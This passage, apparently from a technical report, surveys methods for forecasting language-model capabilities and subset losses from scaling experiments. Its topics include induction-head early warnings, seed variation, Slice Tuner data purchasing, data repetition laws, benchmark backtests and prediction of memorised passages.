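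Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability almost perfectly, a median of 975 steps in advance. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but only 50 steps in advance, so it mostly detected a change already under way. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs, some with a wider model and others with a different artificial language. The predicted 300-step interval contained the actual time in 10 of 10 runs with the wider model and 9 of 10 with the different language.

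Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not acquire induction, for example because their data contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms at first. But in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. Combining the head with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

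The sign gives little warning. Across 80 runs, it appeared about 84% of the way to the ability's emergence, so a forecaster would have to continue the run for only about 19% longer to see the ability itself. The method also requires knowing the ability's mechanism, and Howe tested it on very small models and one simple ability. The method is more useful for watching a run in progress than for planning a model ten times larger. Methods such as POLCA, which splits the loss on each token into parts, might find signs for abilities whose mechanism is unknown, but nobody has tried using them to forecast.

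### Different runs learn at different times

Baherwani and colleagues found that the point in training at which a model learns an ability can vary considerably between runs with the same data. They tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top choice. The differences were much larger than they would be if models learned an ability after a fixed number of examples. If that number were 10,000, random differences in how many examples a model had seen would shift the timing by only about 1%.

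The same ability arose at different points across the ten runs and never arose in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average and more reliably. On the task of repeating a string, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The other three tasks showed the same general pattern: repeating part of a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

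Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint gained much of that ability. A model has to learn the right pattern among many, and when it does depends partly on its starting parameters. On artificial tasks, models with more heads learned faster, possibly because each extra head is another chance to learn it. The language models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters and the abilities were elementary, so it's unclear how much the timing varies for complex skills in large models.

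In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested the trained models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, even though a series with only one model of each size might improve suddenly. The two groups remained when they measured the loss instead of exact answers.

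They found the same thing in a language model, though less directly. They randomly reinitialised the last layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on mixtures of news and exam questions, 80 times per mixture. With 10% exam questions, the 500-million-parameter models split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all ended up in the higher group. Much of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The models also started from the same pretrained parameters, so the results don't show how much complete training runs would differ.

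A forecast of the scale at which a capability will appear should therefore give a probability for each scale. The invented numbers below show what goes wrong otherwise. The second row gives the true chance that a run at each scale learns the skill. The third gives the chance that a forecaster who trains one model at each scale first sees the skill there.

| Model size, relative to the smallest | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
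|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of the first success at this size | 0% | 10% | 27% | 38% | 23% |

Two forecasters studying the same process might place the threshold at different sizes, one at 2 and the other at 16. With several runs at each size, they could instead estimate the chance of success and extrapolate it to larger sizes. If they measured 10% at size 2 and 30% at size 4, the log-odds would have risen by 1.35 in one doubling. Adding 1.35 for each further doubling gives 62% at size 8 and 86% at size 16, close to the true values.

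Estimating the chance that a run succeeds takes many runs. Three successes out of ten give an estimate of 30% with a standard error of 14 points. If none of the ten runs succeeds, the true chance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The method also works only when at least a few runs succeed. In the addition experiment, no model with fewer than three layers or two heads per layer learned the skill, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models reached that minimum. Below it, the chance is zero at every size, so there is no trend to extend.

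The forecast should also give the score that a successful run would reach, separately from the chance of success, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. If 30% of runs score 80% and the rest score 0%, the average is 24%, which no single model would score. For a dangerous capability, the scale at which the chance of success reaches 5% may matter more than the scale at which most runs succeed, because a developer usually trains the largest model only once and can't know in advance whether that run will succeed.

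### Listing candidates and grading the warning

A forecaster can apply these methods to a list of possible capabilities as follows.

1. List the abilities that would matter if a larger model had them, and the tests on which every model in the ladder scores at chance. Add any subset whose loss is still on its upper plateau at the largest scale.
2. Write a rule that identifies examples of each ability, and collect problems with correct solutions. Set some aside for fine-tuning and keep the rest for testing.
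3. Measure the loss on the correct answers at every scale, with several seeds at the smaller ones. If it is falling by more than the variation between seeds, extend it and use the exact-answer formula to estimate when accuracy will rise.
4. If the loss is flat, try hints and fine-tuning with increasing amounts of data. Where the skill is easy to count, estimate its frequency too.
5. Run the same steps on an ability that appeared partway up the ladder, using only the models below that point, and on one that none of the models has. This shows whether the method can find a known transition and how readily it gives a false alarm.
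6. Grade the warning and write the forecast as a chance of arrival by each scale.

| Warning | What the measurements show | What the forecast can say |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The loss on the answers is already falling at several scales, or some seeds succeed and the share is rising | A range of scales, with a probability for each |
| Fair | The loss is flat, but accuracy with hints or fine-tuning improves steadily with scale | A wider range, no further ahead than the method worked in the check on known abilities |
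| Poor | Only the frequency of the skill suggests when it will arrive | A rough order of magnitude, or which of several skills will come first |
| None | Neither the loss nor any of the probes changes with scale | No date, only that the ability is unlikely just above the largest run if its transition is gradual |

A capability in the last row should stay on the list. The forecaster can test for it again at each new scale and at checkpoints during the larger model's training, since a narrow transition might begin and end within a single run.

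## When the mix of training data changes

Forecasters who project a curve assume that the larger model trains on the same data mix as the smaller ones. Developers often change the mix by filtering web text more strictly, buying more code, or repeating one kind of text after using it all. Changing one subset's data can also move the curves of other subsets, so correcting a single curve isn't always enough.

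Suppose a developer doubles the share of code, from 9% to 18%, in a run of 256 billion tokens. The new run has 46 billion tokens of code and 210 billion of other text. A run of 231 billion tokens with the old mix would have the same amount of other text but less code, and an old-mix run of 512 billion would have the same amount of code but more than twice the other text. If extra text never raises a loss, the new model's losses must fall between those of the two old-mix runs. The code row in the first section's table follows the curve 0.5 + 3x^(-0.5), where x is the run's total tokens in billions, so the loss on code should be between 0.63 and 0.70 nats. The loss on prose should be between 1.92 and 2.01.

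Computing this range requires no extra training runs, but the range widens as the change in the mix grows. For a large change, the forecaster has to measure how each subset responds to more of its own data.

### Slice Tuner

Tae and Whang built Slice Tuner to decide how much new data to buy for each subset, or slice, under a fixed budget. It aims for low average loss and similar losses on all subsets. They measure unfairness as the average absolute difference between each subset's loss and the loss on all the data.

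Their introductory example has two subsets of equal size with losses of 5 and 3, so the loss on all the data is 4 and the unfairness is 1. The first subset's curve is steep and the second's is nearly flat, so the system might spend the whole budget on the first. Its loss falls to 2, while the other stays at 3. The first subset now makes up 60% of the data, so the overall loss is 2.4 and the unfairness is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5.

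The system works in three steps.

1. Fit the curves. For each subset, train on random samples of several sizes and fit y = b x^(-a), where x is the number of the subset's training examples and y is the loss on its held-out examples. Larger samples get more weight because their losses are less noisy. The formula has no floor, because small datasets rarely show the curve levelling off.
2. Divide the budget. If subset i has n_i examples, choose the number d_i to buy so as to minimise

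   Σ b_i (n_i + d_i)^(-a_i) + λ Σ max(0, b_i (n_i + d_i)^(-a_i) / A − 1)

   while the total cost equals the budget. Here A is the current average loss, and λ sets the importance of fairness. The second sum penalises only subsets whose loss is above average.
3. Buy the data, refit the curves and repeat until the budget runs out.

The problem in step 2 is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer. With λ = 0, the budget goes where the next example lowers the summed loss most per unit of cost. If two subsets both have an exponent of 0.5 and cost the same per example, but one has twice the loss of the other at every size, it gets 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as much data.

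Measuring each curve separately would take 500 training runs with 10 subsets, 10 sample sizes and 5 rounds of refitting. Tae and Whang instead take the same percentage of every subset and train one model on the combined sample. Each model gives a point on every curve, which cuts the number of runs to 50. On pictures of clothing, this cut the running time by a factor of 11 and left the final loss almost unchanged, at 0.346 instead of 0.351.

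However, the shortcut shrinks all the subsets together, so the points lie on whole-run curves, while the optimiser treats them as own-data curves. The two kinds of curve agree only if data for one subset has no effect on the others.

### How subsets affect each other

Tae and Whang tested this assumption on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, using a network that classified people by race. They divided the pictures into eight subsets by race and gender, then added more pictures only to the subset of white men. The loss on most other subsets rose, but the loss on white women fell, probably because the two subsets contain similar pictures. The effects grew as the sizes of the subsets became more unequal.

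Slice Tuner therefore limits how far the mix can shift before it refits the curves. It caps the change per round in the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest subset divided by that of the smallest. In a second example, two subsets have 5 and 10 examples, the budget is 55 new examples and every subset needs at least 10. The system first collects 5 for the smaller subset, which brings both to 10 and leaves a budget of 50. Suppose the optimiser then proposes collecting 10 for the first and 40 for the second. That would raise the ratio from 1 to 50/20 = 2.5, a change of 1.5. If the cap is 1, the system collects only half of the proposal, 5 and 20 examples, which gives a ratio of 30/15 = 2. It then refits the curves before collecting the last 25.

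The table compares buying everything in one round with the most cautious version of refitting, in which the cap never rises. Each cell gives the loss, then the unfairness.

| Dataset | Examples bought | Before buying | One round | With refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6,000 | 0.423 / 0.255 | 0.327 / 0.174 | 0.300 / 0.134 |
| Mixed-MNIST (clothing and digits) | 6,000 | 0.299 / 0.198 | 0.266 / 0.181 | 0.223 / 0.111 |
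| UTKFace (faces) | 3,000 | 0.590 / 0.097 | 0.578 / 0.077 | 0.572 / 0.069 |
| AdultCensus (income records) | 500 | 0.264 / 0.104 | 0.253 / 0.094 | 0.251 / 0.093 |

Refitting helped most on the two MNIST datasets. On Mixed-MNIST, acquiring all the data in one round lowered the average loss but raised the largest gap between a subset and the whole from 0.69 to 1.17. With refitting, that gap fell to 0.49.

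Slice Tuner also did better than collecting equal amounts of data for every subset or adding data until all subsets were the same size. With 3,000 new clothing pictures, it reached a loss of 0.341 and an unfairness of 0.173, compared with 0.355 and 0.230 for both simpler rules. On Mixed-MNIST, the simpler rules needed 15% to 100% more data to match Slice Tuner's loss.

The system kept its advantage when each subset started with only 30 examples and the fitted curves were poor, with a loss of 0.475 against 0.508. Tae and Whang explain that the system needs only the relative height and steepness of the curves. Forecasting is harder because it needs the loss itself. Tae and Whang tested only small classifiers with a few thousand examples, and they kept the hyperparameters fixed as the data changed.

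### Reweighting text by learning time

Developers can use similar information to decide which passages to show a language model more often. Wang and colleagues, who used sigmoid fits to find a learning time for each token, tried this in two ways on a 290-million-parameter model.

In the first experiment, they trained a reference model and measured when it learned each of 1 billion tokens of candidate training text. A model has to read a whole passage to predict any token in it, so they scored passages rather than tokens. A passage's score was the share of its tokens that the reference model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They sorted the passages into ten groups by score, then sampled more often from the highest-scoring groups and less often from the lowest. When they continued training from step 2,000 on this new mix, the validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

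In the second experiment, they fitted a power law to each passage's loss and extended it to estimate how much further the loss would fall. After the first 1,000 steps of a new 5-billion-token run, they repeatedly moved sampling weight towards the passages with the largest predicted falls. Counting from the start of reweighting, the model reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained with ordinary sampling.

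A power law suits a whole passage better than the sigmoid that the same paper fits to single tokens, because a passage's loss averages over many tokens. The gains show that the predictions ranked passages usefully, but not how accurate each predicted loss was.

How reweighting changed the curves matters more for forecasting. Wang and colleagues studied this with the arithmetic expressions they had used to control the spread of learning times. They trained one model on equal numbers of ten lengths and another on a mix dominated by short expressions. The two models learned the test examples in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87, though the order was less stable for examples learned late. The comparison covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose drop fell within the measured range in both runs.

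They then resumed training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of a 400,000-step run. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of sampling weight from expressions the model had learned long before to expressions the reference run learned soon after that step. Training reached its target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast. The drops came earlier but were no steeper. Moving the weight to expressions the reference run learned much later made little difference.

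This suggests that when a subset's share of the training data changes, a forecaster can correct the forecast by keeping the shape of the subset's curve and the rough order of learning, and using small runs to estimate how far the learning times move. Real text is harder to control than arithmetic, judging by the gap between 1.12 and 5.6, so the correction would need testing on language models of several sizes.

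### Whether small models rank data as large ones do

Such a correction relies on small runs, so it works only if a change of data affects small and large models alike. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute, on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and arXiv papers. Across the ten datasets, the small model's loss explained at least 97% of the variation in the large model's loss on four of six test sets. It explained 89% on The Pile and 65% on SQuAD, a set of reading questions.

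The relation held even on some tests, such as HellaSwag, where the small model scored no better than guessing. This is encouraging for forecasting because a small model's loss can show the effect of new data before its accuracy does. The relation weakened for the smallest model, with 40 million parameters, on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

The two models' losses can be highly correlated without being equal, so to use the relation in a forecast, a developer would have to train a few large models on different data and fit a line through the pairs of losses. The ten datasets also differed greatly. Developers more often have to separate two filtered versions of the same web text, which is harder than separating arXiv papers from Wikipedia.

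Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes, each a choice of sources, filters and duplicate removal. Many of the recipes were variants of the same web collections. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether small models trained on the two correctly predicted which recipe gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about 2% of the compute of the larger runs.

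Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to several sizes for each recipe and compared the projected scores. None of the eight methods they tried ranked recipes better than comparing scores at a single size with the same compute. This is disappointing, because learning curves should in principle do better by accounting for one recipe overtaking another. They saw the recipes' curves cross often, although random variation made real crossings hard to identify. A ranking at one size misses every crossing beyond that size, but extrapolating adds the error in each slope. When recipes have nearly equal scores, that error can be larger than the difference between them.

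The probability that small models gave to the correct answer usually predicted the larger models' accuracy ranking at least as well as the small models' accuracy did. On two programming tests that were too hard for the small models, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80%. It didn't help on two mathematics tests.

*DataDecide* uses the same training configuration for every recipe at a given model size. Developers normally tune the learning rate to the data they have chosen, and changing the learning rate can reverse a ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a public web dataset with a version that had more of the repetition removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the original at one learning rate, but better on the version with less repetition at a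 slightly higher rate.

They explain the reversal by looking at a single update. With learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η g + (η²/2) c

where g measures how well the gradient on the training data matches the gradient on the validation data, and c is the effect of curvature. Suppose recipe A has g = 1 and c = 12, while recipe B has g = 0.8 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0078. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.04 and B by 0.06. The ranking changes at η = 0.05, although the data stay the same.

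They propose training the small models at learning rates of 10^(-5) to 10^(-6), far below the usual 3 × 10^(-4), so that the curvature term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and tuned larger models was below 0.75. At rates below 10^(-4), it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models.

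This fix helps with choosing data but not with forecasting a loss. A model trained at such a low rate learns slowly and ends with a much higher loss than a tuned one, so its losses can't serve as points on the future model's curve. A forecaster who wants the loss for each recipe still has to tune every rung of the ladder, and do so for each recipe.

### Subsets that run out

A developer who wants to keep the mix fixed may run out of one kind of text. Suppose only 10 billion tokens of good code exist and the mix is 9% code. Runs of up to 111 billion tokens can use fresh code throughout, but a run of 256 billion has to show the model each code token 2.3 times on average, and a run of 4,096 billion, 37 times. If the ladder stops at 64 billion tokens, none of its models has trained on repeated code, so the fitted curve can't reflect the effect of repetition.

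In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) varied the number of passes over a pool of 100 million tokens and trained a separate model to completion for each number. The pool made up 80% of the training mix, and the rest was fresh web text. More passes at first lowered the loss on held-out text from the same source as the pool, then raised it as the model overfitted.

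The best number of passes over the data changed with model size. On Wikipedia text, it was 48 at 35 million parameters, 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million. On a collection of formal mathematics and code, 16 passes beat 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16, with half as many tokens. On legal cases, training the 520-million-parameter model with the number of passes that was best at 80 million raised the loss by 2.5 nats.

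One of Wang and Kanamori's formulas explains why larger models can prefer fewer passes. For a model with N parameters and r passes, it gives

L = A_N + B r^(-1/2) + P N r

The second term falls as training continues. The third is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best number of passes, r = (B / (2PN))^(2/3), which is 4.6 times smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters.

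They fitted this formula to models with 35 to 80 million parameters and fixed its predictions before training any 200-million-parameter models. It predicted 9.7 passes for medical papers and 11.4 for legal cases, and the best measured numbers were 11 and 12. The formula was less accurate when extrapolated further. For the mathematics and code collection, a fit to the two smallest sizes predicted 4 passes at 520 million parameters, but 8 worked better.

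Their other, more cautious method uses smaller models to choose three numbers of passes to test at full size. For each number, they measured how much worse it did than the best one, fitted a straight line to these gaps against the logarithm of model size, and extended the line to the target size. They then kept the three most promising numbers. On medical papers and legal cases, these three included the best of the seven numbers tested, at both 200 and 520 million parameters. They estimate that this method, including the runs at smaller sizes, would take 66% less compute than testing all seven at 520 million parameters.

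The results depend on the training design. Adding passes in these experiments also lengthened training and added web text. Wang and Kanamori note that a concurrent study with a fixed number of tokens per parameter found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. Wang and Kanamori also used a standard weight decay of 0.1, which keeps parameters small and limits overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that for a 257-million-parameter model with 100 million unique tokens, much stronger weight decay and a retuned schedule lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 nats. Some of the harm from repetition may therefore come from the training settings, and better settings would shift the curve.

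The same paper shows that the Chinchilla law, which treats the effects of model size and data as independent, fails for repeated data. Having less unique text cost larger models more, across sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's alternative, SoftQ, combines the two effects before taking the power:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the limit shifts from one resource to the other. When one resource is plentiful, the excess loss follows the quantization model's power law for the other. The researchers fitted both laws to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens, then predicted the runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. However, the increase in unique tokens was small and all the unique text came from one source, so the formula still needs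 testing on a scarce subset within a larger mix.

To forecast performance on a scarce subset, a developer can limit that subset in smaller training runs. For example, a small model limited to 1 billion unique tokens of code repeats them as often as a model trained on ten times as many tokens repeats 10 billion, if code makes up the same share of both runs. The number of repetitions then matches, but the ratio of parameters to unique tokens may not, so the developer needs several model sizes and a formula that links size and data.

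### New training methods

A new training method can add a separate learning curve, whereas a change of data shifts the existing one. In reinforcement learning, the scale is the number of graded attempts at problems, or the compute used for them, rather than the number of tokens of text the model has read. Developers began using reinforcement learning at large scale in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A series of models of increasing scale trained only to predict text provides no points on the reinforcement learning curve, even if it predicts the loss well.

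Suppose three pretrained models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, solve 5%, 9% and 15% of a set of mathematics problems. A smooth projection gives about 24% for the next model. If the developer also trains that model with reinforcement learning on similar problems and it solves 60%, the projection may still have been right about pretraining. The forecaster can check by testing a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning began. Without that copy, the forecaster can't tell how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning and how much from an error in the projection.

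The break may appear in only some subsets. Reinforcement learning works most directly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so accuracy on these may jump while accuracy on history questions barely moves. The loss on ordinary text can rise, because the training no longer rewards the model for imitating human writers. An accuracy curve for each kind of problem is therefore more useful here than a loss curve on text.

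Once the method exists, the forecaster can build a ladder for it by giving each pretrained model several amounts of reinforcement learning. This produces a grid with two scales, like the grid of model sizes and unique tokens above, and the effects of the two scales may not simply add up. A small model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward to learn from, so the same amount of reinforcement learning may do little for it and a lot for a larger model.

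The effect of a training method can't be measured before the method exists, so a forecast from pretraining curves should name the training stages it covers. Its error bars should not be presented as covering methods that nobody has tried.

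## How subset forecasts have turned out

Most of the evidence on subset forecasts comes from backtests, and most of it concerns benchmark scores rather than losses. The results vary a lot with how narrow the subset is and how the researchers judged the forecast.

### How to score a forecast

A backtest should cover the same gap in scale as the real forecast. If the future model will use ten times the compute of the top rung, the forecaster should fit only the models that used at most a tenth of the top rung's compute.

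The size of an error means little without a baseline, and two simple rules can provide one. The first predicts no change, so each subset keeps the loss it had on the largest fitted model. The second predicts that every subset's loss will change by the same percentage as the aggregate, so if the forecaster expects the aggregate loss to fall by 21%, the rule predicts a 21% fall for every subset. The table shows both rules applied to the invented subsets from the first section. The forecaster has models trained on up to 16 billion tokens, the target is 256 billion, and the aggregate forecast is exactly right.

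| Subset | Actual loss | Error if nothing changes | Error if the subset follows the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Code | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Digits of sums | 2.30 | 0 | 0.48 |

A separate curve for prose can hardly beat the second rule, because prose makes up 90% of the aggregate. A separate curve for code has more room to improve on it. On the digits, whose loss has not moved yet, a separate curve and the no-change rule give the same forecast. That forecast is 2 nats too high at 4,096 billion tokens, where the loss on the digits drops to 0.30. An average error over all subsets would hide this, so the forecaster should report the errors for small and flat subsets separately.

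Forecasts should also include a range, which the forecaster can score. An 80% range should contain the result about 80% of the time, but a small test can't show this reliably. With ten independent results, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see six or fewer inside the ranges 12% of the time. Very wide ranges pass the test without being useful. The interval score accounts for this by adding the range's width to a penalty for missing, which for an 80% range is ten times the distance from the range to the result. Lower scores are better. If the loss turns out to be 2.2 nats, a range of 1.9 to 2.1 scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2, and a range of 1.5 to 2.5 scores 1.0.

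The strongest test is a forecast that the researcher fixes before the larger model exists. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict what a model will do, except for its pretraining loss. A useful record is dated and gives the subsets, formula, ranges and scoring rule. Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in May 2024, so they could check them on models released that summer. It also helps to forecast a model that somebody is going to train, unlike the 325-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model that Snell and colleagues chose.

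### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run, including the 29 that Gadre's group left out of its 17-test average. For each test, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted every model's score against its loss on validation text. They called a test predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) were predictable.

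They sorted the other 28 tests into five types. On inverse tests, scores fell as the loss improved, and on nonmonotonic tests they rose and then fell, or the reverse. Scores on noisy tests followed a trend with a lot of scatter, and scores on trendless tests followed no trend. On breakthrough tests, scores followed a curve such as a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

The 39% figure comes from one set of small models and one list of tests. If every model guesses on a test, the scores will show no trend, though a larger model might reveal one. The figure is also about predicting scores from loss, so it isn't evidence against forecasts of the loss.

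The choice of validation text could also reverse a comparison. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. On HellaSwag, the two groups fell on the same curve when scores were plotted against loss on C4. When scores were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. This is probably because the RedPajama models had trained on code, so their loss on it was low for their general ability. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better at the same C4 loss, but the C4 models looked better at the same code loss. A ladder with a single data mix avoids this problem, but a forecaster can't use its curves to compare mixes.

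They then compared the results with those from *DataDecide*, which shares ten tests with the earlier study. To put the models on the same axis, they measured the loss on C4 for 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints. Three of the ten tests behaved differently in the two sets:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in *DataDecide* and a nonmonotonic one in the earlier study, which had used fewer answer choices.
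- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was visible across the wider range in the earlier study.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both, but with different shapes and amounts of noise.

The BoolQ case supports the main reply to the 39% result, that better measurement may recover the regularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow for this, noting that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how to set them up, and that scaling laws for tasks might become reliable in the same way. Lourie and Cho, working later with other colleagues, found smooth curves for the average loss once they had tuned each small model thoroughly. Ruan and colleagues found that using more models also helped on tasks that had looked emergent.

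Better measurement can remove noise and widen the range of losses, which might make many of the noisy and trendless tests predictable, but it's less likely to help with the inverse ones. In the later study, a lower loss did not lead to a higher score on some tests, even with careful tuning. Nobody has yet repeated the count of 46 tests with well-tuned models, so we don't know how far the 39% would rise.

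### Extrapolating benchmark scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Lukas Finnveden, 2020) used the GPT-3 paper's scores for eight models of different sizes to forecast the scores of larger models. All eight had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so model size alone was a poor choice for the horizontal axis. Finnveden instead plotted scores against validation loss and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out the model size and amount of data needed to reach each loss.

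The tests fell into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension. Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. Most categories improved at a similar rate, and their scores formed nearly straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Finnveden fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the categories. He expected the line to overestimate scores above about 90%, and thought the sigmoid was more likely to underestimate scores than to overestimate them.

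The first check came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens. That is about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compares PaLM's scores with sigmoids fitted only to the GPT-3 models:

| Result | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above the trend | SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests |
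| On the trend | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below the trend | Completing passages, working out what pronouns refer to, answering factual questions |
| Large gain, roughly as a sigmoid would suggest | ANLI |

PaLM's average over the categories was almost exactly on the trend. Finnveden put little weight on this, because the average counted every category equally and he had guessed the maximum score for each test. He also noted that training methods had improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the old trend was arguably underperforming. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss on the same text, so Finnveden had to infer the model's position on the horizontal axis from its size and data.

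The forecast soon became hard to check. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, but it reported losses on different text, with a different tokenizer. In the discussion below the 2022 post, Finnveden concluded that he could not convert his forecasts to the new scale. His third post, from 2023, adds PaLM 2 and GPT-4. A forecaster who wants to check a subset forecast years later should therefore keep the validation text and score every new model on it, in units such as bits per byte that don't depend on the tokenizer.

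*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a larger backtest on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its size and data, fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and forecast the scores of the stronger ones. For overall BIG-Bench and MMLU scores, the average error was 6 percentage points when the target model had ten times the compute of the largest fitted model. The error grew as this gap in compute widened, and the method worked badly when all the fitted models had low scores.

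Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to forecast. The forecasts beat both chance and a rule that always predicted the task's average score, and more than half had errors below 10%. But a minority were far off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Quoting the typical error for such tasks will therefore understate the risk of a large miss.

Another kind of backtest holds scale fixed and moves forward in time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of public models fine-tuned in many different ways. For each of six benchmarks, they took the models from one period and fitted a sigmoid curve of score against pretraining compute, meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores. They then counted how many models from the next period scored below the curve. The periods were mostly three months long.

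On four of the benchmarks (BBH, two sets of hard exam and science questions, and a test of multi-step reasoning about stories), the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models crossed the boundary more often than intended, because the best score achievable with a given amount of compute kept rising. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the calibration error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped, but the constant came fairly close. Zhang and colleagues tested only compute levels that both periods covered, so the results don't show whether the forecasts hold for larger models.

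### Which passages a model will memorise

A language model can repeat parts of its training data word for word, which is a problem if the data include private information. An engineer might want to know before a large training run which passages the model will memorise. Each passage gets its own forecast, so the subsets are about as small as they can be.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used smaller or partly trained Pythia models to predict which training passages the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. The Pythia models all saw the same text in the same order. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most probable continuation matched the next 32 tokens exactly.

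Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the large model did memorise. Recall is the share of its memorised passages that the smaller model had predicted. Recall matters more to the engineer, because an expensive model may leak a passage that the forecast missed, while a false alarm wastes a cheap model.

| Predictor | Compute, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
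| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, fully trained | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 12 billion parameters, 16% of the way through training | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion parameters, 86% of the way through training | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Even a model trained with more than half the compute of the full run missed a fifth of the passages. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues concluded that small models were not a viable way to make this forecast. They compared the result to emergence, because the larger model memorised passages that the smaller ones showed no sign of learning.

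In the same data, the number of memorised passages is much easier to predict than which passages they are. The number that both models memorised equals both the small model's count times its precision and the large model's count times its recall. Dividing recall by precision gives the small model's count as a share of the large one's, which is 43% at 410 million parameters and 60% at 1.4 billion. A power law through these two points predicts the 12-billion model's count with an error of about 8%, although the 1.4-billion model identifies only 55% of the passages the 12-billion model memorised.

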